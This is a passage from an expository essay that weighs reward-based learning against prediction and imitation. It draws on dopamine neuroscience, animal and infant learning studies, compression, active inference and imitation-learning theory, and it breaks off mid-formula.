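The best evidence that animals learn from errors in predicted reward comes from brain cells that release the chemical dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice should have come, even though this was more than a second after the light and nothing else had happened in between.

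A temporal-difference error would follow the same pattern. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey can't tell when the light will come on. Before training, every value is 0, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. After training, the light raises the predicted return from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. When the juice arrives, the reward is 1 and no further reward is expected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A neuron that responded only to juice would still fire when the juice arrived after training, and wouldn't go quiet when it didn't.

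The same idea explains an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used blocking to test whether dopamine causes learning. They activated rats' dopamine neurons when the reward arrived after both cues, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

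Sutton and Barto published their temporal-difference models in the early 1980s, years before anybody applied them to these recordings. They based the method on animal behaviour, so we should expect it to fit behaviour fairly well, but they didn't fit it to neurons. The match with the neurons is incomplete. Schultz and colleagues report that 55 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons respond in this way, and that the neurons also respond briefly to new things that bring no reward.

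### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron compares the reward with the same prediction of the average reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), using recordings from mice that received drops of seven different sizes in random order. If the neurons shared one prediction, they would all switch from firing less than normal to firing more at the same drop size. But a drop of 5 microlitres made 13 of 40 neurons fire significantly more than normal and 10 fire significantly less. Both kinds of neuron turned up in the same animal, so the variation wasn't only between mice.

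The researchers had expected this because of a method that improves artificial agents, in which separate predictors give different weights to positive and negative errors. Suppose a reward is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. A predictor that weights both kinds of error equally settles at the average, 5. One that gives positive errors three times the weight settles at 7.5, because an error of +2.5 pushes the prediction up as much as an error of −7.5 pushes it down. With the weights reversed, the prediction settles at 2.5. Together, a range of such predictors can represent how the rewards are distributed. In the mice, the neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors also tended to switch at larger drops, as the method requires.

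*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found a similar mixture of optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, and neurons that were optimistic about one set of cues tended to be optimistic about another. An animal with such neurons has the information to tell a guaranteed reward of 5 from a 50% chance of 10, even though both have the same expected return. Its value function therefore holds more information than the one in Sutton's common model, but it still learns from errors in predicted reward.

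### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) present a more serious challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose an algorithm, ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), in which an animal learns by looking back from a reward to see which events came before it more often than chance would explain. On their account, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

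Suppose a mouse hears a tone ten times, always followed by sugar water, and gets sugar water another 30 times without the tone. Looking forward from the tone, the mouse can expect sugar water 100 per cent of the time. Looking back from the sugar water, it finds that the tone came first for only 10 of the 40 rewards, or 25 per cent. It can work out the first figure from the second if it knows how common tones and rewards are, because 25 per cent of 40 rewards is 10, which is also the number of tones. So it doesn't have to make a prediction every time it hears something, which could save a lot of effort in a world with many sounds and few rewards.

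The two accounts usually predict the same dopamine signals, so Jeong and colleagues ran eleven mouse experiments where the predictions differed. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, where they considered the evidence for the standard theory strongest. In one experiment, mice new to laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals errors in predicted reward, the response to the drops should be largest at first and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar water in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

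In another test, the mice had learned that sugar water came 3 seconds after a tone, and the researchers permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. If later rewards are discounted, the longer delay should make the tone less valuable. The mice soon adjusted when they licked, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. The researchers also trained mice on two cues in a row and suppressed their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but every mouse learned the task.

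These results are hard to reconcile with the usual form of temporal-difference learning, but the theory's predictions depend on what the mouse's state contains, such as how it tracks the time since the tone. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every possible state, and that their own framework also includes a kind of prediction error. They object, with some justification, that the theory can't be refuted if its defenders are free to choose any state. Other evidence supports the standard theory. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* found that dopamine signals in three regions of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, resembled temporal-difference errors overall, though the signals in some regions had a positive or negative bias.

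The dispute has continued since then. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and a reward by adding more rewards. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they had their own cue. If the animals were learning by looking back from rewards to cues, both kinds of extra reward should have weakened the link equally, so Qian and colleagues concluded that the animals were learning forward predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* answers that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as alike. When the extra rewards had a cue, every reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the original link. This is possible, but it adds an assumption to the retrospective theory about how the animal represents its world. Supporters of forward prediction do the same when they change the state in their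 models.

The strongest newer evidence for looking back comes from how fast animals learn. In most standard models, a mouse learns more in an hour if it experiences more pairings of cue and reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards, so six rewards spaced ten minutes apart teach about as much as sixty spaced a minute apart. A temporal-difference learner could imitate this by using a larger step size when rewards are rare, but the basic algorithm gives no reason to do so. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also connects dopamine's gradual rise before some rewards with the timescale of the animal's environment.

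As of late 2026, neither side has a decisive result. The outcome bears on whether brains use Sutton's algorithm. It matters less for his claim about animals, because on both accounts the mouse learns from what happens to it, without being shown the correct response.

### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, once a day. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found none for the first ten days. On day 11 its rats still made roughly seven errors before finding food at the end for the first time. On day 12 they made roughly three, about as many as the rats that had been fed from the start.

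The simplest temporal-difference learner could not do this. The first time it finds food, it updates only the value of the last choice point. On the next run, the change reaches the choice point before that, so the food affects the value of the first of the fourteen only on the fourteenth rewarded run. A learner can speed this up by remembering its whole route and giving credit to every choice along it. But the rats had made several wrong turns on day 11, and such a learner would give those some of the credit too. If the rats had already built a transition model of the maze, they needed to learn only that there was food at the end, and could then plan a route to it.

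Tolman called this latent learning. Defenders of reward learning replied that even the unfed rats were rewarded for finishing, for example with a trip back to the home cage, and that the food only gave them a reason to use habits they already had. The maze experiment alone doesn't rule this out. Wilfred Brogden's 1939 experiment with dogs is harder for them to explain. He repeatedly presented a bell and a light together, with no reward or punishment, and then paired one of the two with a mild shock to the paw. Afterward, the dogs often lifted their paws in response to the other one, although it had never come before a shock. They must have learned that the bell and the light went together.

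Dopamine may also help with this kind of learning. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) gave animals a reward and then a cue. The cue came too late to predict that reward, but the animals still learned to associate the two. When the researchers inhibited dopamine neurons at the moment between reward and cue, the associations did not form. They suggest that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal rather than a signal of value. If so, the same neurons could help train both a value function and a transition model.

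Human infants also learn without reward. In an experiment published in 1996 by Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport, eight-month-olds heard two minutes of artificial speech made up of four invented words, including "golatu" and "daropi", in random order and without pauses. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next one, so "go" was always followed by "la". At the end of a word, any of three syllables could come next. The infants then listened for an average of 6.8 seconds to words from the stream and 7.6 seconds to sequences such as "tudaro", which joined the end of one word to the start of another. Infants often listen longer to less familiar sounds, so they had evidently learned where the words began and ended.

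"Tudaro" had also occurred less often than "golatu", so the infants might have noticed only which sequences were more common. The same researchers ruled this out in 1998 by making some words rarer, so that the joined sequences occurred as often as those words.

These findings are evidence that animals and children don't learn only from reward. That is consistent with Sutton's view, since his transition model learns from everything the agent observes. The infants fit his view slightly less well than the rats do, because the rats explored the maze for themselves, while the infants, like the kittens that rode in the carousel, had no control over what came next. The infants learned a small world model by listening, much as a language model learns from text, though on a vastly smaller scale.

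### Errors without a teacher

Around 1970 David Marr and James Albus separately proposed that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, learns from error signals much as a supervised network does. Each of its Purkinje cells receives many thousands of weak inputs and one very strong one, called a climbing fibre. In their theory, the climbing fibre's signal changes the strength of the weak inputs.

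A reflex that steadies our vision shows how this could work. When you turn your head, your eyes turn the other way to keep the image still. Suppose your head turns 10 degrees to the right but your eyes turn only 8 degrees to the left. The image slips by 2 degrees, and the direction and size of the slip show that the eyes should have turned 2 degrees further. A reward signal could show only that the result was a bit blurry, so the brain would have to try both larger and smaller eye movements to find out which was better.

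The slip gives the brain the same information as a label would, because it shows how far the eye movement was from the correct one. The target is a still image, and the wiring between the eyes and the muscles turns the error into a correction. If supervised learning means learning from this kind of error, it probably does happen in nature. But Sutton could say that this isn't supervised learning because nobody gave the brain an example of the correct eye movement, and the cerebellum isn't a counterexample if the definition requires somebody to supply examples.

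The division between a cerebellum that learns by supervision and a dopamine system that learns from reward may also be too neat. In 2015 Shogo Ohmae and Javier Medina recorded climbing-fibre signals in mice that were learning to blink before a puff of air hit their eye. At first the signals followed the puff, but as the mice learned, signals also appeared in response to the cue that predicted it, much like a temporal-difference error.

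### Newborns and their elders

When Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, Sutton asked, "What about the first six months?" He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes around, with no examples to copy. But in 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants between 12 and 21 days old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or pushed out their lips. Such imitation would be remarkable, because infants that young have probably never seen their own faces.

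Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested infant imitation on a much larger scale in 2016. They showed 106 infants eleven different gestures and other displays at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The infants stuck out their tongues at an adult who was doing the same, but they did so just as readily in response to some of the other displays. Meltzoff and colleagues answered in 2018 that the procedure made imitation hard to detect, and that the data still showed infants imitating tongue protrusion. In 2021, Jacqueline Davis and colleagues analyzed 336 published results and found a positive effect on average, but the only factor that explained why results differed was which research group had produced them. That is a reason to be cautious about the average, and Sutton's doubts about the first few months are reasonable.

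They don't extend to older children. In an experiment Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten published in 2005, a person showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, making it visible that those steps did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children still copied them.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people depend on their tendency to copy even useless steps. Patel described Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone. Henrich's best example may be bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate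 illness, but leaves some cyanide, which can cause serious damage over several years.

A cook who relied on trial and error would probably learn to skip the slow steps. Dinner would taste fine without them, nobody would feel ill, and she would have more free time, so every temporal-difference error would reinforce skipping them. The harm would come years later, after thousands of other meals. She is much safer copying her mother, even if neither of them knows what the steps are for.

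Speaking to Patel, Sutton did not dispute Henrich's account but called imitation "a small thing" on top of trial-and-error and prediction learning. He told Sequoia Capital that learning from others is extremely important, and Javed said that contact with human culture would be part of an agent's experience. The cook's experience does include seeing her mother at work, but she adopts the method because her mother uses it, not because of any result she has observed, so she is still learning by imitation.

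Imitation may well need little brain machinery beyond what other mammals have, but people can't easily do without the knowledge it passes on. Henrich describes an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people in an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors lost the ability to make kayaks and bows. Although they had the same brains as their grandparents and every reason to experiment, they did not get it back until other Inuit arrived in the 1860s.

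### How a finch learns its song

A young male zebra finch learns to sing from an adult, usually his father. He first memorises the adult's song, then starts to babble, and over several weeks of practice his own song comes to resemble the one he remembers. A finch that grows up without hearing an adult sing develops an abnormal song, and so does a bird that can't hear itself practise. Masakazu Konishi showed the effect of deafness in 1965 by deafening white-crowned sparrows after they had heard an adult's song. The sparrows had evidently memorised a sound rather than a set of instructions for the muscles, because such instructions would still have worked after they went deaf.

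In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches. About half the times a bird sang a particular syllable, they played a sound that made the bird hear it as distorted. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when the usual moment of distortion passed without any. Schultz had seen the same pattern in monkeys given juice, but the birds received no external reward. The most natural explanation is that the brain compares the song the bird hears with the song it is trying to sing, and treats a better match than expected as a reward.

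Birdsong partly supports both Henrich and Sutton. A young songbird copies its target song from an adult, and without one it never learns a normal song. But the adult can't show the bird how to move its vocal muscles, so it has to find the movements by trial and error. A child probably learns to say "Paris" in much the same way, getting the sound from other people and then finding out how to make it.

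### What a squirrel can show

Sutton is therefore right that animals have to find their own movements, and that prediction and trial and error are basic to how they learn. But at least children and songbirds do something like imitation, which he denies. His claim that nature contains no supervised learning is true only if supervised learning means that somebody supplies the correct output and that this output is a muscle movement.

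A finch can't copy its father's muscle movements, but a language model's output is the next word, so a recorded sentence gives it exactly the output it needs to copy. There may be other reasons not to train machines by imitation, but the obstacle that rules it out for finches doesn't apply.

When Patel said that no animal can go to the moon, Sutton answered that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as "a small veneer on the surface". Alfred Lin, one of the Sequoia interviewers, pointed out that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human knowledge has grown enormously. Sutton agreed that we are fundamentally the same machine as people were then. The similarity fits his view that culture isn't part of the basic machinery, but it doesn't show that a squirrel has nearly all of that machinery. A child from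 10,000 years ago could presumably learn to read in a modern school, which a squirrel could not do.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that animals are a source of inspiration for artificial intelligence, not a constraint on it. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. For example, computers were proving theorems long before robots could climb trees, though squirrels climb trees and can't prove theorems. The order in which abilities evolved is therefore a poor guide to the order in which engineers will produce them.

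Sutton himself departs from biology where machines have an advantage. Every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but he told Patel that a digital mind could do it once and pass a copy to the next. He expects this to matter much more than learning from people. No animal can do this, and he is right not to count that as an objection. By the same reasoning, the fact that squirrels don't learn by reading is not an objection to language models.

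## Could prediction alone produce intelligence?

If a machine doesn't have to learn the way a squirrel does, it might learn most of what it needs by predicting recorded data, without having a goal or acting. Several well-known researchers think prediction is the main component of intelligence, or even the only one. Sutton's agents also predict constantly, so the disagreement is about how much prediction can do without the rest of the agent.

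### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known case that prediction alone could produce intelligence. He imagines a language model that has read a detective novel up to the sentence where the detective names the culprit. To predict the name, the model must have followed the clues. Sutskever thinks that, for text in general, a model can predict the next word well only if it understands the people and events that produced the words.

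The argument is easier to check with arithmetic. A model that has to continue "37 × 48 =" could have memorised the answer, since there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any model could store, so the only practical way to get every answer right is to multiply.

This suggests a link between prediction and compression, because a rule for multiplying takes up much less space than a table of products. Claude Shannon made the link exact in 1948 by showing that if a predictor gives a word the probability p, the best code for that word uses about −log₂ p bits. If the novel has eight equally likely suspects, naming the culprit takes 3 bits, because 1/8 is 2⁻³. A reader who has narrowed them down to two needs only 1 bit. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains, the loss that training reduces in a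 language model is the average length of such a code.

Measuring prediction in bits also shows a weakness in Sutskever's example. Suppose the model needs 4 bits per word on average and the novel has 100,000 words, or 400,000 bits. Narrowing eight suspects down to two saves 2 bits, which improves the model's total by 0.0005 per cent. A model could therefore predict novels very well and still be bad at working out who committed the crime. Sutskever can answer that once a model has mastered spelling, grammar and style, it can improve only on the hard words. That is reasonable, but it means that a model that predicts well may still be very far from predicting "well enough" to identify the culprit.

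### A text model that compresses sound

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it with each symbol. In an example from *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the predictor gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so an A narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.45. It then gives the next letter, I, a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36, a width of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The code is a binary number inside the final interval. Likely texts have short codes because they end in wide intervals, which take fewer binary digits to specify. A receiver with the same predictor can reverse each step to recover the text.

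Delétang and colleagues used this method with Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text. It compressed small greyscale pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, an image format, compressed the images to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. Chinchilla's weights didn't change during the test, so it had to pick up the patterns in each piece from the piece itself, which was only 2,048 bytes long. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia made the images and speech larger, in some cases more than doubling their size.

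However, these figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, a smaller language model, compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of their size, but the receiver would also need the model's weights. With those included, the total was about 14 times the size of the original. The experiment is good evidence that predicting text can teach a model to find patterns in other kinds of data, but it doesn't show that the model had found a compact theory of the world.

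In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that no machine can compute. It averages the predictions of every possible computer program, giving a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. When used to encode data, it needs at most L bits more than any L-bit program would. If a 10,000-bit program captures the patterns in some data, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most 10,000 extra bits to learn them, even if the data run to trillions of bits.

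Compression has also served as a test of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea from text-compression tests in 1999 to the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia, and cites evidence that models that compress better also do better on other tasks. But Marcus Hutter, who set up the prize, combined a predictor like Solomonoff's with a reward to maximise when he designed AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent. An agent can use a predictor to estimate how likely each future is, but it needs something else, such as a reward, to choose which one to bring about.

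### Why not sit in the dark?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark think brains don't need a separate reward. On their view, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error. It can do this by changing the prediction or changing the world. If you expect to feel a cup in your hand and don't, you can stop expecting it, or you can pick up the cup.

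According to Friston's free energy principle, living things resist disorder by keeping their surprise low. Surprise here means −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the agent's model gives to an observation o. To calculate it exactly, the brain would have to sum over every possible cause of what it senses. Friston therefore proposes that the brain minimises free energy, which it can calculate and which is never smaller than the surprise. He calls the theory active inference when it covers the choice of actions as well as perception.

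An obvious objection is that an animal that wanted to avoid surprise should go into a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing is more predictable. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must serve some purpose beyond reducing surprise.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the model used to predict, and an animal's model includes expectations it was born with, such as being fed and warm. In the notation of *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, the animal minimises its average surprise given its model m, H[S|m], rather than the unpredictability of its surroundings, H[S]. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.2 to being in a kitchen at noon and 0.001 to sitting in the dark with nothing to eat. Her surprise is about 1.6 in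 the kitchen and 6.9 in the dark room, so she should go to the kitchen. A bat may expect the dark, in which case it would have no reason to leave.

This answers the objection, but it puts the goal into the model. Ordinary predictions change when evidence contradicts them. Somebody locked in a dark room for a month would learn to expect darkness and hunger, her surprise would fall, and she would lose her reason for leaving. She would keep looking for food only if her model contained an expectation of being fed that stayed the same however hungry she got, and such an expectation functions as a preference.

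Friston's supporters mostly accept this. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes between active inference with and without preferences. A person in a laboratory judging which way dots are moving may not care about the answer, so reducing error only makes the judgement more accurate. An animal in the wild has to get what it prefers, and the preferences in its model make it act to get it. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects another reply, that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about what they will find outside. An agent could be just as optimistic about finding its preferred darkness inside.

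Active inference represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, and the agent chooses actions by their expected free energy. *Scaling active inference* (2019) divides this quantity into two parts. One measures how well the predicted observations match the preferences, and the other measures how much the agent expects to learn, like a curiosity bonus. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows when such an agent also maximises reward. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, infers its situation exactly and has sharp enough preferences, the standard version maximises reward only one step ahead. A version that also predicts its own later beliefs and choices can do so over any finite number of steps. So active inference is another way to describe an agent with a goal, and it doesn't show that an agent can do without one.

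### The cherry on the cake

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* that prediction is the basis of both life and intelligence. An organism has to predict what will keep it alive, and he sees the success of language models as evidence that prediction can also produce much of what we call thinking. But his definition of intelligence also includes influencing one's future, which is close to the ability to achieve goals in McCarthy's definition.

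Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues on more practical grounds that most learning comes from prediction. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning to predict the data as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. His reason was that a reward gives the learner a few bits now and then, whereas a video gives it millions of bits to predict. Sutton agrees that most of what an agent learns comes from observations, but he disagrees with LeCun about how much of it an agent can learn before it acts for itself.

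LeCun also keeps a role for reinforcement learning. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a machine with a cost module. One part of the module is fixed and measures something like pain or hunger, and the other, the critic, learns to predict future costs. The critic is a value function with the sign reversed. The machine also has perception, a world model and an actor that plans with the model, so its parts closely resemble those of Sutton's common model. The main difference is that its training relies heavily on watching, as V-JEPA 2's does.

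Friston, Agüera y Arcas and LeCun all give the predictor something to aim at or influence. Sutskever's argument doesn't, so it needs another way to get from prediction to action. The simplest is imitation. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model able to predict a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess, by making the moves it predicts. The model doesn't need a goal of its own, because the grandmaster's goal has already shaped the moves.

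### Copying an answer and judging an action

Two formulas show how such a copier differs from a reinforcement learner. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Supervised learning, including imitation, changes the weights in proportion to

∇ log π(a*|s)

where a* is the recorded answer and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. A standard form of reinforcement learning, called the policy gradient, uses

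(G − b) × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here a is the agent's own action, G is the return that followed, and b is the return the agent expected. The action becomes more probable if G is greater than b and less probable if G is smaller.

Suppose a chess program gives three moves probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and a master chose the third. One supervised update can raise the third move from 10 to 32 per cent. Now suppose there is no master. The program expects to win half the time, plays the first move and loses, so G − b is 0 − 0.5. One update of the same step size lowers the first move from 70 to 65 per cent and raises the others to 24 and 11. (Both calculations use the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, with a step size of 1.)

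Imitation is much faster when somebody knows the answer, but its formula has no term for how the game ended. The second formula becomes the first if we set G − b to 1 and use recorded actions. Imitation therefore treats every recorded action as equally successful.

### One mistake leads to another

A program that learns by copying can also make mistakes that lead to situations its training didn't cover. Suppose it learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who never leaves her lane. If it makes a small mistake and drifts toward the edge of the road, it has no recordings of what to do there, so it may make another mistake and drift further.

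Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that if the copier disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the recorded steps, and each step on the road carries a penalty between 0 and 1, its extra penalty over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, that is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the worst possible total. A program that is 99 per cent accurate on the recordings could reach this total if it always got the first step wrong and that mistake left the vehicle in a ditch for the whole trip.

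Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the program drive. The expert then labels each situation the program got into with the action she would have taken, and the program trains on these labeled examples along with the old recordings. After several rounds, it has examples of how to get back from the verge. The extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over right afterward. If she can recover at once, u is about 1 and uTε is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the mistake takes the car over a cliff, u can be 100 and the bound gives no improvement.

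DAgger supports Sutton's view that an agent should learn while it acts, but not his view that it needs a reward, because an expert still supplies the correct actions.

Later work made copying look better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed copiers that minimise the same logarithmic loss as language models. They found that the loss from imperfect copying need not grow with the length of the task at all, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range. Until the copier first disagrees with the expert, both are in exactly the same situations, so what matters is the chance of any disagreement during a run. A long run offers more chances to disagree, but a recording of a long run also teaches the copier more. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that

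loss ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the range of the total reward, N is the number of policies the copier chooses among and n is the number of recorded runs. With a million policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14 per cent of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The older arithmetic still holds if the copier's error rate stays at 1 per cent. Foster and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the rate should fall as the runs get longer. The copier must use the same weights at every step, as language models do, and must be able to represent the expert's policy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had found that growth with T² is unavoidable in general, but that result allows a separate rule for each step, so a longer task leaves more to learn. In simulated walking and an Atari game, the copiers did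 about as well on long runs as on short ones, but the results for generating text were less clear.

If the big world hypothesis is right, the second condition will rarely hold, because a copier will rarely be able to represent a human expert exactly. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied models that can't represent their source exactly. When these models are trained to predict the next word, their errors grow with the length of the text, compared with the best the model could have done. Training can be made more robust, but no next-word objective removes this growth entirely.

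Imitation is harder for robots than for chatbots, because a robot's action is a continuous quantity such as a force, which an imitator can never match exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die away on their own. In their experiments, choosing several actions at once helped, as did using policies with more complicated randomness. Recordings of the expert that cover a wide enough range of situations can also prevent this growth. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid it in every case.

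### Mistaking an action for evidence

Even a perfect predictor can go wrong when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that don't include what the expert was told, and in every record the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. Because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it then predicts the prize with certainty, although its real chance is one half.

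Another example from Ortega and colleagues, with five levers, shows how the error can persist. An expert knows the best lever and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The model initially assigns a 20 per cent probability to lever 3 being the best. It pulls lever 3 and gets nothing.

After lever 3 pays nothing, the model's estimate that it is the best lever should fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. The chance that lever 3 is the best and pays nothing is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the chance that it isn't the best and pays nothing is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, which gives 0.05/0.65. But the model also treats the pull as evidence that lever 3 is the best, because experts pull the best lever most often. The two figures become 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.06, so its estimate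 rises to 0.03/0.09, or about 33 per cent.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(a), which give no evidence about hidden facts. The calculation then leaves out the 0.6 and the 0.1 but keeps the evidence from the payout. Each version of the model had three sample runs of twenty pulls. The uncorrected model settled on a wrong lever in two of its runs, while the corrected model ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three. Six runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities above explain the difference.

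Teaching a model to do this is harder than correcting a formula. Ortega and colleagues let the model act, ask the expert what she would have done, and score the model on the probability it gave to her choice. The game then continues from the model's action, not hers. This method needs an expert who is available during training, and the researchers show that recordings of the expert alone aren't enough in general, however many there are. The problem nearly disappears if the observations reveal what the expert knew, as they would if the boxes were transparent.

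Language models can have the same problem. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The name is now part of the text the model has to continue, and in most of its training text, people who named an author knew who it was. So the model may continue as if Maxwell were certainly the author.

They found a related fault in how a model predicts its own later moves. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random, and then chooses its own moves by predicting what a winner would play. Among the random players, an eighth start with a diamond and win, and a quarter start with a heart and win. The model therefore starts with a diamond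 only a third of the time. It predicts that a player who starts with a diamond will usually play a heart later and lose, even though the model itself would play two more diamonds.

Retraining the model on its own games fixes this. In the first round, a third of the games start with a diamond, and all of these are won. The other two thirds start with a heart, and half of these are won. Each opening accounts for half of the wins, so the retrained model chooses a diamond half the time. With further rounds, that share rises to two thirds, then four fifths, and approaches 100%. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining such a model on the results of its own actions leads it to the best policy. But a model trained this way is learning from its own experience which actions lead to reward, which is close to what Sutton recommends.

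### What a capable agent has to know

Achieving goals can also require prediction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have one.

They assume a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions never change. It receives a goal made up of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. They also assume that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They make no assumption about how the agent works or was trained.

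In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of goals. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70 per cent of the time, and that the agent will push it ten times, returning to the closed door after each try. It can aim for at most r successes or for more than r. When r is 3, a good agent aims for more than 3. As r rises, it eventually switches to the other goal, and an observer can see from its actions when it does. A perfect agent switches at 7, so the observer can infer that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With 100 pushes, the agent switches at 70, which narrows the range to between about 69 and 70 per cent.

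By repeating this for every action, an observer can recover a whole transition model from the agent's choices. If the true probability of an outcome is p, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

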